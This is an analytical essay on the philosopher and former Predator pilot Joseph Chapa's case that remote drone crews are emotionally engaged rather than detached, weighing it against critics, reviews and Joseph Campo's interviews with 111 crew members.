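# Joseph Chapa on distance, intimacy and the moral experience of drone crews

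## Who Chapa is, what drone crews do, and the charge against them

Joseph Chapa is a US Air Force officer and philosopher who flew the MQ-1 Predator, an armed drone whose pilot sits at a ground station, often on another continent. He argues that killing from thousands of miles away does not make drone crews morally or psychologically distant from what they do. He rejects the popular pictures of them as people who treat war as a video game or as casualties ruined by post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD).

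The Air Force calls these drones remotely piloted aircraft (RPA). The armed ones discussed here are the Predator and its larger successor, the MQ-9 Reaper. Chapa made his case at length in a book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022). In her review for The Strategy Bridge, *#Reviewing Is Remote Warfare Moral*, the political scientist Christine Sixta Rinehart quotes his most direct statement of his view, that with some exceptions, crews are "emotionally engaged in their lethal work yet not ravaged by PTSD."

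Chapa is a former Predator pilot. Air University Press' *Lt Col Joseph O. Chapa* credits him with more than 1,400 hours as a pilot and instructor pilot, and Hachette Book Group's *Joseph O Chapa* adds that he taught philosophy at the Air Force Academy. According to Marine Corps University's *Lieutenant Colonel Joseph O. Chapa, USAF*, he received his Oxford doctorate in 2020 with a thesis called *The Limits of Liability in War*. He then became the Department of the Air Force's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, and most recently served in the Air Force chief of staff's Strategic Studies Group. It is unclear whether he has since retired. Air University Press describes him as "soon retiring". Air Education and Training Command's *Air University Press new book announcement* (2026) still called him a lieutenant colonel in August, but retired officers keep their rank, so this is little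 evidence that he was still serving. He knows from experience what drone crews see on screen, but he also has a stake in how the public sees his colleagues, so his claims are worth checking against other crews' accounts and medical data.

### A crew's shift

Troops at an airfield near the fighting launch the aircraft, then pass control over a satellite link to a crew elsewhere. *Convenient Killing* (Cole, Dobbing and Hailwood, 2010), a hostile briefing from the pacifist Fellowship of Reconciliation, describes how drones in Afghanistan took off from Kandahar and were flown by operators at computer screens in a specially designed trailer in the Nevada desert, some 7,500 miles away.

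The pilot, a commissioned officer, flies the aircraft and releases its weapons. The sensor operator, often much younger and sometimes straight out of high school, runs the cameras and holds a laser on the spot where the missile should land. Outsiders easily confuse the two jobs. *Remotely Piloted Aircraft and War in the Public Relations Domain* (Chapa, 2014) opens with a magazine story about a nineteen-year-old "young pilot" who had enlisted from high school, a background that fits a sensor operator rather than a pilot. These two are the crew proper, though Cole and colleagues also count a third person, who talks to ground troops and commanders.

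Many other people are involved. In *Drone geographies*, the geographer Derek Gregory writes that one round-the-clock patrol of four aircraft has a staff of 192, of whom 133 work outside the combat zone. Senior officers and military lawyers follow operations from a base in Qatar, while image analysts in the United States study the video.

Much of the work is watching. Shifts nominally last eight hours but often run over. On some missions the crew follows one man for days or weeks to learn his "pattern of life": when he leaves the house, whom he meets, and who his family are. Cole and colleagues distinguish between planned killings of particular suspects, general patrols, and calls to help troops in a firefight. When helping troops, a crew may first see its target shortly before killing him. Any effect of long watching on a crew is therefore limited to some of the strikes.

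When a crew is supporting ground forces, a joint terminal attack controller must clear the crew to fire, with the ground commander's consent. Crews can disagree with the controller, though Rinehart notes this may be awkward. Once cleared, the pilot releases a Hellfire missile or a 500-pound bomb, allowing for a lag of about two seconds between a command and the aircraft's response. The sensor operator guides the weapon with the laser, and so has to keep looking at the place where people are about to die.

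After a strike, the crew uses the aircraft's camera to check the result. It can zoom in until the wreckage and the bodies appear to be about ten feet away, a view that a fighter pilot seldom gets. The crew then debriefs and completes the paperwork. Crew members based in the United States drive home afterwards, and someone who killed a man in the morning may be at a child's soccer game that evening.

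### The PlayStation charge

People were comparing remote piloting to video games before the comparison became an accusation. In October 2009 P. W. Singer, who wrote *Wired for War*, a book on military robots, said in a radio interview that remote piloting was "like a video game" and that engineers had modelled most such systems on the Xbox or the PlayStation. A month later, Hentoff (2009) repeated the remark in a newspaper column, *Extremely lethal video war games*. Singer's point about the consoles was about the design of the equipment.

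Philip Alston made the charge about the operator's state of mind. He was then the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. Alston (2010), in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on Extrajudicial, Summary or Arbitrary Executions*, gave the matter one paragraph. He wrote that because operators sit thousands of miles from the battlefield and work entirely through screens and an audio feed, "there is a risk of developing a 'Playstation' mentality to killing". Critics of drones cite him for the phrase, though he may not have been the first to use it. He proposed a modest remedy, which was for states to train operators who had never faced battle to respect the laws of war. The longer extract in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that reprints much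 of the report, shows that crews were not his main concern. He worried more that politicians and commanders might be tempted to stretch the legal limits on whom they could kill, because the weapon posed no risk to their own forces.

In a report to the United Nations General Assembly that August, Alston spelled out the step he had left implicit, that an operator far from the battlefield and in no physical danger might become more willing to use force. He still wrote of what "could potentially" happen. Cole and colleagues, writing a month later, were much less cautious. They wrote that operators see "mere blips on a screen" where there are human beings, and that the danger of a culture of "convenient killing" might justify banning armed drones altogether. The social critic Laurie Calhoun went further. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, an article on stereotypes of drone crews, quotes her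 as saying that the military trains operators to kill "in the manner of sociopaths".

According to the charge, distance and a screen make the people below seem unreal to drone operators, who therefore feel little reluctance to kill, and so fire sooner and on weaker grounds. The absence of danger is supposed to add to this effect, since nothing in the trailer forces operators to take the war seriously. The argument depends mostly on the claim about perception. If crews do see people as people, the charge no longer explains why they would kill too readily, although they might still do so for some other reason.

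Cole and colleagues cite an American air attack on a convoy in Afghanistan in February 2010 that killed 23 civilians. A US military inquiry found that the drone operators had "downplayed" the presence of civilians because they wanted the attack to go ahead. This is damning but ambiguous evidence for detachment. Men who saw only blips might behave that way, but so might men who cared a great deal about American soldiers nearby and had persuaded themselves that the convoy was a threat.

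### Why distance should make killing easier

The theory behind the charge predates armed drones. Its best-known advocate is Dave Grossman, a former US Army officer who wrote *On Killing*. Joseph Campo, an Air Force lieutenant colonel with operational experience in the Predator and the Reaper, explains the theory as background to a study based on interviews with 111 crew members.

Grossman starts from the idea that most people strongly resist killing another human being, and that even soldiers under orders often fail to fire. He then plots that resistance against distance. It is greatest at arm's length, where a soldier has to use a knife or his hands, still high at twenty feet with a rifle, and almost gone when a crew drops bombs from 20,000 feet. Grossman says he knows of no sign that bomber crews or gunners refuse to do their work. He gives the example of the bombing of Hamburg in the Second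 World War, in which aircrews were killing civilians. From that height, he writes, the killer "could feel fascinated and satisfied with his work." Campo infers that a drone crew, which would sit further along the axis than any bomber crew, should have very little resistance left, or none.

The screen seems to make matters worse. Grossman holds that several other kinds of separation work as well as physical distance, including the "mechanical" kind that comes from seeing the enemy through a device. Campo cites a study of Israeli snipers in which one man compared looking through a rifle sight to watching television. The sniper said he knew his target was real, but the sight still made the target "less human". Drone crews operate at the greatest distance in the history of war and see their targets only through a device, so they look like the theory's extreme case.

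Some of the evidence for a natural resistance to killing is weak. Campo cites records showing that of about 5,000 American fighter pilots who flew against Germany, almost 3,700 never shot down an aircraft. Reluctance to kill might explain this, but so might lack of skill, which Campo also mentions, or never meeting a German aircraft in a favourable position.

The more serious difficulty is how Grossman measures distance. He defines his ranges partly by what the attacker can see and hear. At close range the attacker can see and hear the victim unaided, and at long range he cannot see the victim without technology. For most of history, greater distance meant a worse view, so nobody had to ask which of the two made killing easier. Drone crews are far away but have a good view, so the theory gives no clear prediction for them until someone answers that question.

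### Four kinds of distance, two kinds of harm

It helps, then, to split "distance" up. *Physical distance* is the miles between the crew and the people they watch or strike. *Visual distance* is how near those people appear, given what the camera shows. Chapa contrasts these two when he says that a crew may be as much as eight thousand miles from the target while their eyes are eighteen inches from it, on the screen. *Psychological distance* is how far a person is emotionally and mentally detached from those whom his or her actions affect. *Moral distance* is how far a person fails to regard them as mattering, or fails to regard the act as his or her own responsibility. (Grossman uses "moral distance" more narrowly, for the conviction that one's own side is in the right.)

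Psychological distance does not always increase with physical distance. A bomber crew at 20,000 feet over Hamburg was less than four miles from the people it killed but could not make out their faces. A Reaper crew in Nevada is 7,500 miles away, but it may have watched one man for two weeks and may find his death hard to forget. Pilots in cockpits also rely on screens. In Live Science's *Drone Wars*, the former F-18 pilot Mary Cummings recalls seeing everything through cameras and screens, and finds no huge difference between being "5,000 miles away or 5 miles up". If she is right, any detachment that screens cause in drone crews should also affect most modern pilots.

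Moral distance doesn't require physical distance. Glenn Gray, an American intelligence officer in the Second World War, was amazed by how many soldiers thought their oath had relieved them of responsibility. One version of this excuse was "I freed myself of the consequences for what I do." A drone crew could make a similar excuse, since a controller cleared the shot and lawyers were following the operation. A sensor operator could grieve over a death and still think of it as somebody else's decision.

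Killing may also harm the killer in more than one way. PTSD is a diagnosable disorder that follows trauma, with symptoms such as intrusive memories, avoidance and heightened alertness. *Moral injury* is lasting harm, such as guilt, shame or a sense of betrayal, from doing or witnessing what violates one's deep moral beliefs. It is not a separate formal diagnosis, and the name is contentious. The US Marine Corps prefers "inner conflict" to avoid implying that anyone broke the law. The two can occur together, but guilt does not require danger. An operator who guided a missile onto a house and then saw a child's body in the ruins could feel guilty for years without ever having been at risk. Such guilt is hard to reconcile with the PlayStation picture, because people don't feel guilty about hitting what they see only as a blip on a screen. The contrast between moral injury and that picture is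 less clear if, as some writers hold, moral numbness is also a kind of moral injury.

Chapa makes three claims that evidence could support or undermine, and he is more committed to some than to others. He asserts outright that crews are usually not detached. He allows for exceptions, so one callous pilot would not refute him.

Chapa only suggests that long watching creates intimacy, at least in the book as The Strategy Bridge presents it. The eighteen inches describe only where the eyes are. Three weeks of looking might lead to attachment, but it might equally lead to boredom.

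Chapa flatly denies that PTSD has ravaged the crews, but he treats moral injury as a real danger for them. The further claim that moral injury is more common or more serious than PTSD would require figures for both conditions, and moral injury is difficult to count because it has no formal diagnosis.

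## Chapa's arguments against the PlayStation charge

### The video-game analogy

Chapa, then a captain, first answered the charge in his 2014 article on drones and public relations. He thought people compared drone flying to gaming partly because they had seen little of it except the equipment, and he pointed to the Air Force's own television advertisements. The writers he criticized included Mark Bowden, who had likened remote killing to the game *Call of Duty*, and Kiel Brennan-Marquez, a human rights fellow at Yale, who wrote of an eighteen-year-old "basically playing video games" in a Nevada bunker.

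Chapa accepts that flying a drone resembles playing a video game. The pilot and the gamer both sit in a dark, air-conditioned room with several monitors, a headset and a microphone, and neither feels the physical strain of flight. Critics infer from this resemblance that the two must be in a similar frame of mind, so the pilot takes a real death no more seriously than the gamer takes a simulated one. Chapa calls this a faulty analogy, because two things that are alike in one respect may differ in others.

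He concedes that this reply may be weak, because it shows only that detachment does not follow from the equipment, and crews might still be detached. So he looks for people who use similar equipment but whom nobody accuses of losing touch with reality. His best example is a radar approach controller at Boston's Logan airport, who also sits in a dark room in front of screens, guiding airliners through cloud. If the controller forgot what the screen stood for and let two Boeing 737s collide, more than 250 people would probably die. Chapa wrote that no drone strike had killed that many. His other example is the general in charge of air operations across the whole region, who works in a similar room. He argues that anyone who thinks screens detach pilots from reality should be writing just as many articles about the general.

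Air traffic controllers are a good counterexample to the claim that screens by themselves make people forget the human beings at the other end. An airliner on a radar screen looks much less like a group of people than a family on a Reaper's video does, and controllers still take the passengers seriously. But their job is to keep everyone alive, so they have nothing to gain from forgetting that the passengers are real. A crew about to fire does have something to gain, since the shot may be easier to take if the man below seems less than human. We can therefore learn little from controllers about how screens affect people who have a motive for detachment.

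The general is a worse example, because some critics would accuse him too. In the 1970s the psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, drawing on his therapy sessions with Vietnam veterans, described a "numbed" warfare in which technology puts attackers so far from their victims that, psychologically, the victims do not exist. Olsthoorn (2022), in *Killing from a Safe Distance*, sees Lifton's criticism as a forerunner of today's complaints about drones. Anyone who agrees with Lifton could answer Chapa's challenge by extending the charge to the general.

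Chapa's last argument in the article is that a single case of PTSD in a crew member would show that the equipment is not enough to cut people off from reality. His reasoning is roughly that if the equipment were enough, everyone who used it would be as detached as a gamer. Video games do not cause PTSD, so a crew member who developed PTSD from the work could not have been that detached. In a footnote, he admits that the argument depends on the premise about video games, which seems fairly safe, and says he is willing to rely on it. He also had real cases in mind, since he mentioned a small number of documented ones in *Drones, Ethics, and The Indispensable Pilot*, a CIMSEC essay from about the same time.

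A later diagnosis of PTSD doesn't refute the PlayStation charge, because the charge concerns the pilot's state of mind when he fires. The philosopher Robert Sparrow made a relevant point in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare* (2015), his reply to Jesse Kirkpatrick, another defender of drone crews. People can suffer trauma over something they "had no moral qualms about doing at the time". Sparrow suspects that this is reasonably common, because the memory of having felt untroubled is part of what later hurts. If he is right, a pilot might fire as casually as a gamer and still develop PTSD a year afterwards. Such a case could still support Chapa in one respect, because if the trauma came from a strike, the crew member learned what he had done mostly through the same screen, so the screen did not hide it from him permanently.

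Even if all these counterexamples worked, they would not refute Alston's own version of the charge, because he wrote only of "a risk". Smoking causes lung cancer, though most smokers never get it. Screens might similarly make callousness more common among pilots while leaving most of them serious. Only evidence about how crews think and behave could rule that out.

### Killing as sacrifice

In March 2018 Chapa went further and argued that a drone pilot who kills in defence of another person can be making a sacrifice. His premises are that the pilot runs a psychological risk by killing and acts to a significant degree for reasons other than self-interest. If both are true, the conclusion follows, because sacrifice roughly means accepting a risk of harm for someone else's sake. The argument fits a crew that fires to save a patrol under attack better than it fits a planned killing, where the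 people being defended may be unknown and the threat to them may be months away.

The claim of psychological risk is hard to reconcile with Chapa's view that PTSD is uncommon among crews. If they are rarely harmed, it is unclear what they are sacrificing. In the CIMSEC essay he had already acknowledged that there were few cases, and he called the risk "present but indeterminate". He expected some harm because crews, unlike most soldiers, cannot tell themselves that they killed in self-defence, and he thought the effects might take a long time to appear.

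This is consistent, because a firefighter who comes home unhurt has still taken a risk, and psychological harm includes guilt and moral injury as well as PTSD. But the rarer and milder Chapa says the harm is, the smaller the sacrifice he can claim for crews. The claim is also hard to test, because the risk is hidden and of unknown size, so a crew's good health today would not count against it.

Sparrow agrees that the psychological risk means drone crews need courage, but he doubts that this courage is especially martial. Medics, chaplains and military psychologists run similar risks without being called warriors, and the enemy does not inflict the injury. Chapa can still conclude that crews make a sacrifice, since medics can make one too, but he cannot infer from this that crews are warriors in the traditional sense. He may not need that inference if, as Olsthoorn holds, restraint in using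 violence defines soldiers more than their acceptance of risk does.

Chapa also argued in the CIMSEC essay that crews face some physical danger. A government that wages war from its own territory makes its home bases attractive targets, and an enemy who attacked an operator asleep in her house might also kill her family. Sparrow thinks the danger to crews is very low because the bases are heavily guarded, and he suggests that crews may be safer there than ordinary citizens are.

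None of this would persuade someone who already believed the PlayStation charge, because drone crews would face this kind of psychological risk only if they were engaged in the way that critics deny.

Chapa also argued in 2018, as he had more fully in the CIMSEC essay, that the size of the Earth limits how far a killer can be from his target, and that armed forces had reached that limit with pilots in the United States and targets in Pakistan. He expected later drones to give crews sharper video and more time over the target, but no more distance from it. Crews who had once seen pixels would see a husband and father, and psychological distance would shrink. If so, the long trend behind Grossman's theory, in which new weapons kept moving killers further from their victims, has begun to reverse.

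Taken literally, the claim about geometry is wrong, because points on opposite sides of the globe are more than 12,000 miles apart. The error hardly matters, since a pilot in Nevada is already so far from the fighting that a few thousand more miles would change little. The assumption that better technology will give the crew a better view is less safe. Engineers could also build software that scans the video and picks out what seems important, so that people don't have to watch it all, and a crew might then see less of the man it kills.

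### The judgment gap

Chapa's 2022 book, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, draws on his own experience and, according to Cronshaw's (2024) review of the same title, on interviews with operators, commanders, psychologists and a chaplain. Its main theme is distance. Chapa says that drones have greatly increased physical distances in war but "tremendously reduced visual distances", in a passage quoted by the economist Christopher Coyne in his review for the Independent Institute.

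This helps to explain his view that crews are usually engaged without being ravaged by PTSD. Crews who see their targets clearly have reason to take the killing seriously, but doing so need not make them ill. Cronshaw quotes a related passage in which Chapa writes that a Predator pilot, like a Greek soldier, must learn "to kill but to remain whole". That is an ideal, and the passage doesn't establish how many crew members meet it.

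The book's most original idea is the *judgment gap*, Chapa's term for the distance between where someone exercises judgment and where that judgment takes effect. Unlike psychological distance, which concerns the war's effect on the crew, the judgment gap concerns what the crew can do in the war. Chapa had worked out the idea in a 2021 chapter, *Human Judgment in Remote Warfare* (E-International Relations), where he called it "phronetic distance", after Aristotle's word for practical wisdom.

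He illustrates it with two American attempts to kill Osama bin Laden. In 1998 the Navy fired cruise missiles from the Arabian Sea at a site near Khost in Afghanistan, some 500 miles away. Bin Laden had been on his way there, but he asked his companions whether to go to Khost or Kabul, and they chose Kabul. The officer responsible for the launch could not have known this, and could not have recalled the missiles anyway. In the 2011 raid in Pakistan, the attackers were at the compound themselves. When one helicopter made a forced landing inside it, the pilot of the other decided to land outside, and the team carried on while officials in Washington lost contact with it for 20 to 25 minutes.

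The judgment gap matched the physical distance in these two cases, but Chapa claims that it does not with drones. A crew thousands of miles away can watch events as they happen and hold its fire if something looks wrong.

A pilot whom Chapa calls Captain Andy described a case in which a controller on the ground, under fire and confused, sent the crew instructions for a strike when friendly and enemy forces were about 75 metres apart. The sensor operator felt that something was wrong. The crew compared the instructions with what they could see, realised that the controller had given them his own side's position, and told him so. Sparrow had predicted in 2013 that remote operators, because they were in no danger, would be more likely to follow orders from far away and to wait for them, but this crew questioned its instructions.

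The story is good evidence that the crew used judgment, but it does little to rebut the PlayStation charge, because the crew saved friendly troops and a pilot who cared nothing for Afghans would also have wanted to stop that strike. Chapa has more relevant cases. A sensor operator called Sean told him about strikes that his crew had questioned for fear of killing civilians, and said that by waiting they had been able to hit the target in the open without harming any. Chapa collected these accounts in anonymous interviews in 2019, and says that he did not intend them to support general conclusions.

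Chapa also argues in the book that safety can improve judgment. In another review that shares the book's title, *Is Remote Warfare Moral?*, Kuennen (2023) explains Chapa's point that crews who face less danger may find it easier to weigh the ethics of a strike. But Sparrow notes that this kind of argument is hard to reconcile with the claim that killing stirs strong and troubling emotions in operators. One possible answer is that fear for one's own life clouds judgment in a way that concern for someone else's does not. A crew might also stay calm until the missile has landed and feel the effects later. Even so, if both calm and distress count as signs of engagement, it is hard to say what a detached crew would look like.

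Chapa admits there are limits to what crews can judge. In the E-International Relations chapter he quotes Stanley McChrystal, a former commander of coalition forces in Afghanistan, who warned that people looking at a flat screen think they know what is going on but know only what they see in two dimensions. Crews also need commanders who will support them when they refuse to fire. Most of Chapa's interviewees said theirs did, but he is unsure whether every country that acquires drones will give its crews the same freedom.

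He worries about artificial intelligence for the same reason. He writes that in many cases people, not targeting systems, have caught errors that would have led to disastrous strikes, and that armed forces could lose this safeguard if they automate more of the process. Kuennen reports that in the book Chapa warns that AI-powered semi-autonomous systems could widen the judgment gap. A commander might then be unable to step in when circumstances changed, much like the officer who launched the missiles in 1998. Kuennen wishes Chapa had explored this further instead of concentrating on the past two decades.

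### One-sided intimacy

People can watch others closely and still misunderstand them, as one of Chapa's own stories shows. Captain Shaun, a Reaper pilot, had earlier flown the MC-12, a crewed surveillance plane, over Afghanistan. His crew was watching two people at a culvert under a road when analysts and ground staff following the same video reported that the pair were planting a bomb. Others began to prepare a strike, but Shaun's crew had doubts and repeatedly held up the process. Then the two walked over to a pair of adults, and the difference in size showed that they were children. They had been pulling sticks out of the culvert to let the water through. Chapa rightly tells the story as an example of good judgment, but many people with access to the same video had badly misjudged what the children were doing.

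The children could not explain what they were doing, and they may not have known that anyone was watching. In *Distant intimacy*, the political theorist John Williams (2015) bases an objection on this inequality. He accepts that crews may learn a great deal about the people they watch, but only the crews gain any knowledge. The target cannot look back at them or dispute the information they hold about him, so even if they come to see him as human, he has no say in how they see him. He also "cannot surrender to a Reaper." Williams grants that nobody can surrender to a B-52 bomber either, but he objects that defenders of drones claim to single out people for what they have done as individuals, and then deny them surrender, an individual's last resort in war.

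This leaves intact Chapa's claim that crews know the people on the screen are real, but it casts doubt on how much that knowledge helps the people on the ground. Chapa's partial reply, according to Publishers Weekly's *Is Remote Warfare Moral?* (2022), a short review of the book, is that it is misleading to think of war as a duel between enemies who both risk their lives. That would answer a complaint that drone warfare is unfair, but Williams himself thinks it naive to demand a fair fight. The point about duels does not solve the separate problem that surrender is impossible.

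A close view does not guarantee that the viewer cares. In *Moralities of Drone Violence*, Enemark (2023) agrees with Chapa that the evidence has increasingly discredited the comparison with computer games, and that operators are often deeply engaged. But he also uses eight mechanisms from the psychologist Albert Bandura to describe how people can do harm and still live with themselves. Two of them are easy to imagine in a drone unit. Crews can use language that hides the person, such as "MAM" for a military-age male, and they can spread responsibility among everyone involved in a strike. Chapa counters the idea of shared responsibility by pointing out that the many analysts who take part do not have the pilot's experience of pulling the trigger. This is a reasonable answer for pilots, but it is less clear how it applies to sensor operators, who pull no trigger.

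Coyne, in his Independent Institute review, thinks Chapa has shown convincingly that pilots do not, at least as a rule, have a PlayStation mentality, but he is more troubled by the effects on people on the ground. He quotes David Rohde, a journalist whom the Taliban held prisoner for seven months, who found the drones "terrifying" because nobody below could tell whom they were tracking. Many innocent people shared that fear, and Coyne doubts that just war theory offers any workable way to weigh it against a military gain. His objection also complicates the idea of intimacy, because the long watching that may bring a crew closer to villagers also frightens them, however conscientious the crew is. Chapa maintains that remote operations can be as discriminate, proportionate and necessary as those of traditionally piloted aircraft. He may be right about the strikes, but the comparison leaves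 out the hours that drones spend circling between them.

The Publishers Weekly reviewer called the book "nuanced if somewhat self-serving" and complained that Chapa avoids asking whether drones will encourage leaders to fight more wars. Chapa's stake in the outcome matters more for his choice of stories about crews than for his reasoning about analogies, which anyone can check. Rinehart, in her review for The Strategy Bridge, wanted more about sensor operators' ethical views and their part in decisions.

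## What crews say in interviews

### The dispute over testimony

The claim that drone crews are usually engaged covers thousands of people, but for years the public had heard from very few of them. Chapa (2017), in *"Drone Ethics" and the Civil-Military Gap*, complained that writers on drones made up for this by citing one another. One scholar would cite a second, who cited a third, and at best the original source was a former crew member's interview or memoir. He could nearly count on one hand the crew members who had told their stories, although by then the Air Force had more pilot posts for the Predator and Reaper than for any other aircraft.

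One of his examples is the word "bugsplat". Medea Benjamin, who founded the antiwar group Code Pink, had written that the Defense Department gave this name to a computer program because it showed the dead as blobs like squashed insects, and that the word had become slang for deaths from drones. Artists in Pakistan later laid a huge portrait of a child on the ground for crews to see, and called their campaign "#notabugsplat". According to Chapa, the program predicted how a bomb's blast and fragments would spread around a target, and did not show people. If the bomb hit a house, the blast and fragments would travel further through an open door than through a concrete wall, so the pattern looked like an insect on a windshield. The program was meant to reduce civilian casualties, and had gone by a different name since 2003.

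"Squirters" are people who run from a building during a raid or strike. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson wrote in his 2016 book *Drone* that the name came from an assumption that they wet themselves in terror. Chapa traced this claim to a blog post that made it in parentheses, without a source. He says that on an infrared camera, people leaving a building look like water squirting from a pinprick in a balloon. The word is on an official Air Force list of radio terms, and crews of other aircraft use it too.

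Chapa's examples show how easily a mistake can spread, but they reveal little about how crews think. Benjamin made two claims about "bugsplat", and Chapa refutes only the one about its origin, so crews might still have used the word for the dead. The official definition of a squirter, "a ground-borne object of interest departing the objective area", is also a very impersonal description of someone running for his life.

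Alex Edney-Browne, who has studied how drone warfare affects crews and Afghan civilians, disagrees and thinks even a few testimonies can teach something general. Both may be right, because they have different kinds of lesson in mind. One honest memoir is enough to show that killing by drone can distress the person doing it, and a detailed one may help to explain how. But even twenty would not show how common such distress is, since people who publish memoirs or talk to reporters may differ from their colleagues.

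Chapa's caution applies to his own hours in the Predator, which are one man's experience, and to his 2019 interviews, as he later acknowledged. In 2017 he wanted more crew members to speak and pointed to short Air Force videos in which some described strikes against Islamic State. However, the Air Force had an interest in which crew members the public heard.

### Campo's interviews

A much larger collection of testimony already existed when Chapa wrote. Campo had interviewed 113 Predator and Reaper crew members from thirteen squadrons. He left out two who were sure they had never killed anyone, which left 111 (60 pilots and 51 sensor operators), or about 4.3 percent of the Air Force's crews for these aircraft.

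Earlier Air Force surveys grouped people who had killed with people who had not. This matters because many crew members never fire a weapon. In three of the squadrons Campo visited, only 42, 50 and 64 percent of pilots had used one in combat.

The interviews were private and anonymous, and lasted fifty minutes on average. Campo took notes by hand because nearly all the squadrons restricted electronic devices. He asked each person about their first kill, and then about other strikes that had caused strong feelings, endangered friendly troops or risked unintended harm.

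Chapa sorted the responses into three kinds. Emotional responses were feelings such as pride or sadness. Social responses were changes in how people got on with family, friends and colleagues. Cognitive responses were changes in how they thought about the work, such as wanting to get better at it or wanting to leave. He called a negative response disruptive if it impaired someone's working or social life, and unresolved if the person felt they had not recovered.

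| Response to first kill (of 111 people) | Emotional | Social | Cognitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 82 (73.9%) | 19 (17.1%) | 82 (73.9%) |
| Positive | 63 (56.8%) | 3 (2.7%) | 76 (68.5%) |
| Negative | 36 (32.4%) | 16 (14.4%) | 7 (6.3%) |
| Disruptive | 7 (6.3%) | 15 (13.5%) | 6 (5.4%) |
| Unresolved | 7 (6.3%) | 6 (5.4%) | 5 (4.5%) |

Some people appear in more than one row. Seventeen felt both positive and negative emotions about their first kill, typically satisfaction at having helped friendly troops and regret at having taken a life. Most negative feelings passed within 48 hours, but for ten people they lasted longer.

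Campo's headline figure is that 94 percent had some psychological response to their first kill. This is weaker evidence than it seems because it includes people who were simply pleased, as a gamer is after winning, or who came away wanting to improve as aviators. All but three had shaking hands, a racing heart or other signs of nerves before their first strike, but this may have been partly from fear of making a mistake in front of their colleagues; one said that striking earned "street cred".

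The negative responses are harder to reconcile with the PlayStation charge. One sensor operator had carried out two routine strikes, each killing one man he had tracked for only a few minutes. He needed professional help after the first, and his reaction lasted for weeks.

Four of Campo's interviewees had avoided missions because they were uncomfortable with killing, whereas Grossman had found no case of anyone refusing to kill from long range. Two of the four told their commanders, and the other two quietly rearranged the flying schedule. Four more interviewees disliked killing but continued out of duty or loyalty to their squadron. Twenty-two crew members, more than a third of those he asked, described delaying or refusing a strike because something felt wrong. All 22 believed they had prevented unintended casualties. Campo could not check this, but their accounts suggest that crews do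 not always fire when told to.

### Who had the worst reactions

Similar shares of pilots (31.7 percent) and sensor operators (33.3 percent) felt bad after a first kill, but sensor operators seemed to suffer more lasting or serious effects. Five of the 51 sensor operators had disruptive emotions, compared with two of the 60 pilots, and the same numbers had unresolved emotions. Ten sensor operators and six pilots had negative social responses. Six sensor operators and one pilot had negative cognitive responses, the only one of these differences that was statistically significant. Campo made so many comparisons that one or two might have reached significance by chance, although nearly all the differences were in the same direction.

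He had expected the opposite. British doctors in the Second World War had thought that pilots broke down more often than other aircrew because they bore more responsibility. But a sensor operator, who guides the missile until it hits, may feel just as responsible as the pilot. Sensor operators in the study were also 2.9 years younger on average.

Inexperience was more clearly linked to disruptive emotions. All seven people who had them were among the 35 who had joined drone units without having held any other Air Force job. Nobody who had flown in a crewed aircraft had disruptive emotions. But 12 of the 27 pilots who had come from transport or reconnaissance aircraft had negative emotions after their first kill, compared with one of the ten former fighter and bomber pilots. The fighter and bomber pilots were also much more likely to have felt ready to kill. These groups are small, and the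 difference in negative emotions fell just short of statistical significance.

Campo also noticed that three people with severe reactions came from squadrons that did not usually socialize after missions. He went back through all the interviews and found that 36 percent of people in such squadrons had negative emotions after a first kill, compared with 15 percent where socializing was common. The first group was therefore about 2.4 times as likely to react badly. Campo describes them as over three times as likely, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

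Talking to colleagues after a strike may well help. But Campo looked for this pattern only after the three cases had suggested it, and the more sociable squadrons may have differed in other ways, such as how well they were led. Shifts also made these conversations difficult, since parents who stayed to talk after a day shift might find their children asleep when they got home.

### Games and disconnection

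Every interviewee said that flying a drone in combat was not a video game, and about 85 percent thought the comparison was not worth discussing. They played video games for an average of 2.4 hours a week, though the scholar Christopher Coker had claimed that drone pilots came from a generation that played for more than eighty. The groups that played most were the least willing to accept the comparison.

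Campo overstates slightly when he writes that none of the crew members had ever thought of the job as a game. He quotes one who said it had felt like a game at first and became real only after a deployment. Two others said that gathering intelligence was like a game until they were preparing to strike. If so, the right question may be when crews feel detached, since they spend most of their hours watching.

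Campo also asked whether the distance made them feel mentally disconnected from combat. Fourteen people, or 16.3 percent of those who answered, said it sometimes or often did. Among recruits with no earlier Air Force job, the figure was 28.6 percent.

Thirteen of the fourteen nevertheless had some response to their first kill. Campo suggests that they felt cut off from mission planning and from the troops they supported, but knew that the killing was real. Some interviewees said they wished they could plan and debrief with those troops in person. But his explanation does not fit the person who told him, "I want to be disconnected. It helps me prevent the remorse." This person knew that the people on the screen were real and wanted to feel it less. That is a kind of psychological distance, but it takes effort, whereas the PlayStation charge is that the screen creates distance without any.

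### What long watching did not do

The interviews do not support Chapa's suggestion that watching a target for a long time creates intimacy. Campo asked people who had tracked a target for more than a day whether they had developed deep personal knowledge of him or an intimate connection to him. All of them said no. Nobody recalled any particular reaction to killing a person they had watched for a long time.

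Crew members who had fired while using high-definition video noticed more gore but said it had not affected them.

The circumstances of a strike mattered much more. Negative emotions followed in 52.6 percent of cases when friendly troops were in danger, 66.7 percent when a strike caused or nearly caused collateral damage, and 72.7 percent when it caused or nearly caused unintended casualties. The figure for first strikes that involved none of these events was 27.9 percent, and all three differences from it were statistically significant. But Campo withholds the number of events for security reasons, and the three higher percentages could come from groups as small as 19, 9 and 11. People may also be more likely to remember a near miss if it upset them.

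Several things could explain why tracking made no difference. Campo also withholds how many people had tracked targets and for how long, so there may have been too few cases to show a difference. The question may have been too demanding, because a crew member could be troubled by a man's death without feeling an "intimate connection" to him, and might not admit to feeling one with an enemy. Long watching might also make the target more familiar while convincing the crew that he is dangerous, and it gives them time to prepare themselves, so its effects could cancel out.

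Crews may instead feel attached to the people around their targets. One interviewee said of the families on screen, "Their kids look like my kids." Others spoke of watching funerals. Campo's question was about the targets, so it could have missed these feelings.

The video result counts against Chapa's expectation that sharper video would bring crews psychologically closer to the people below, at least for the new cameras' improvement from 480 to 720 lines. The older picture was already clear, so the comparison cannot show what would happen if crews saw only blips.

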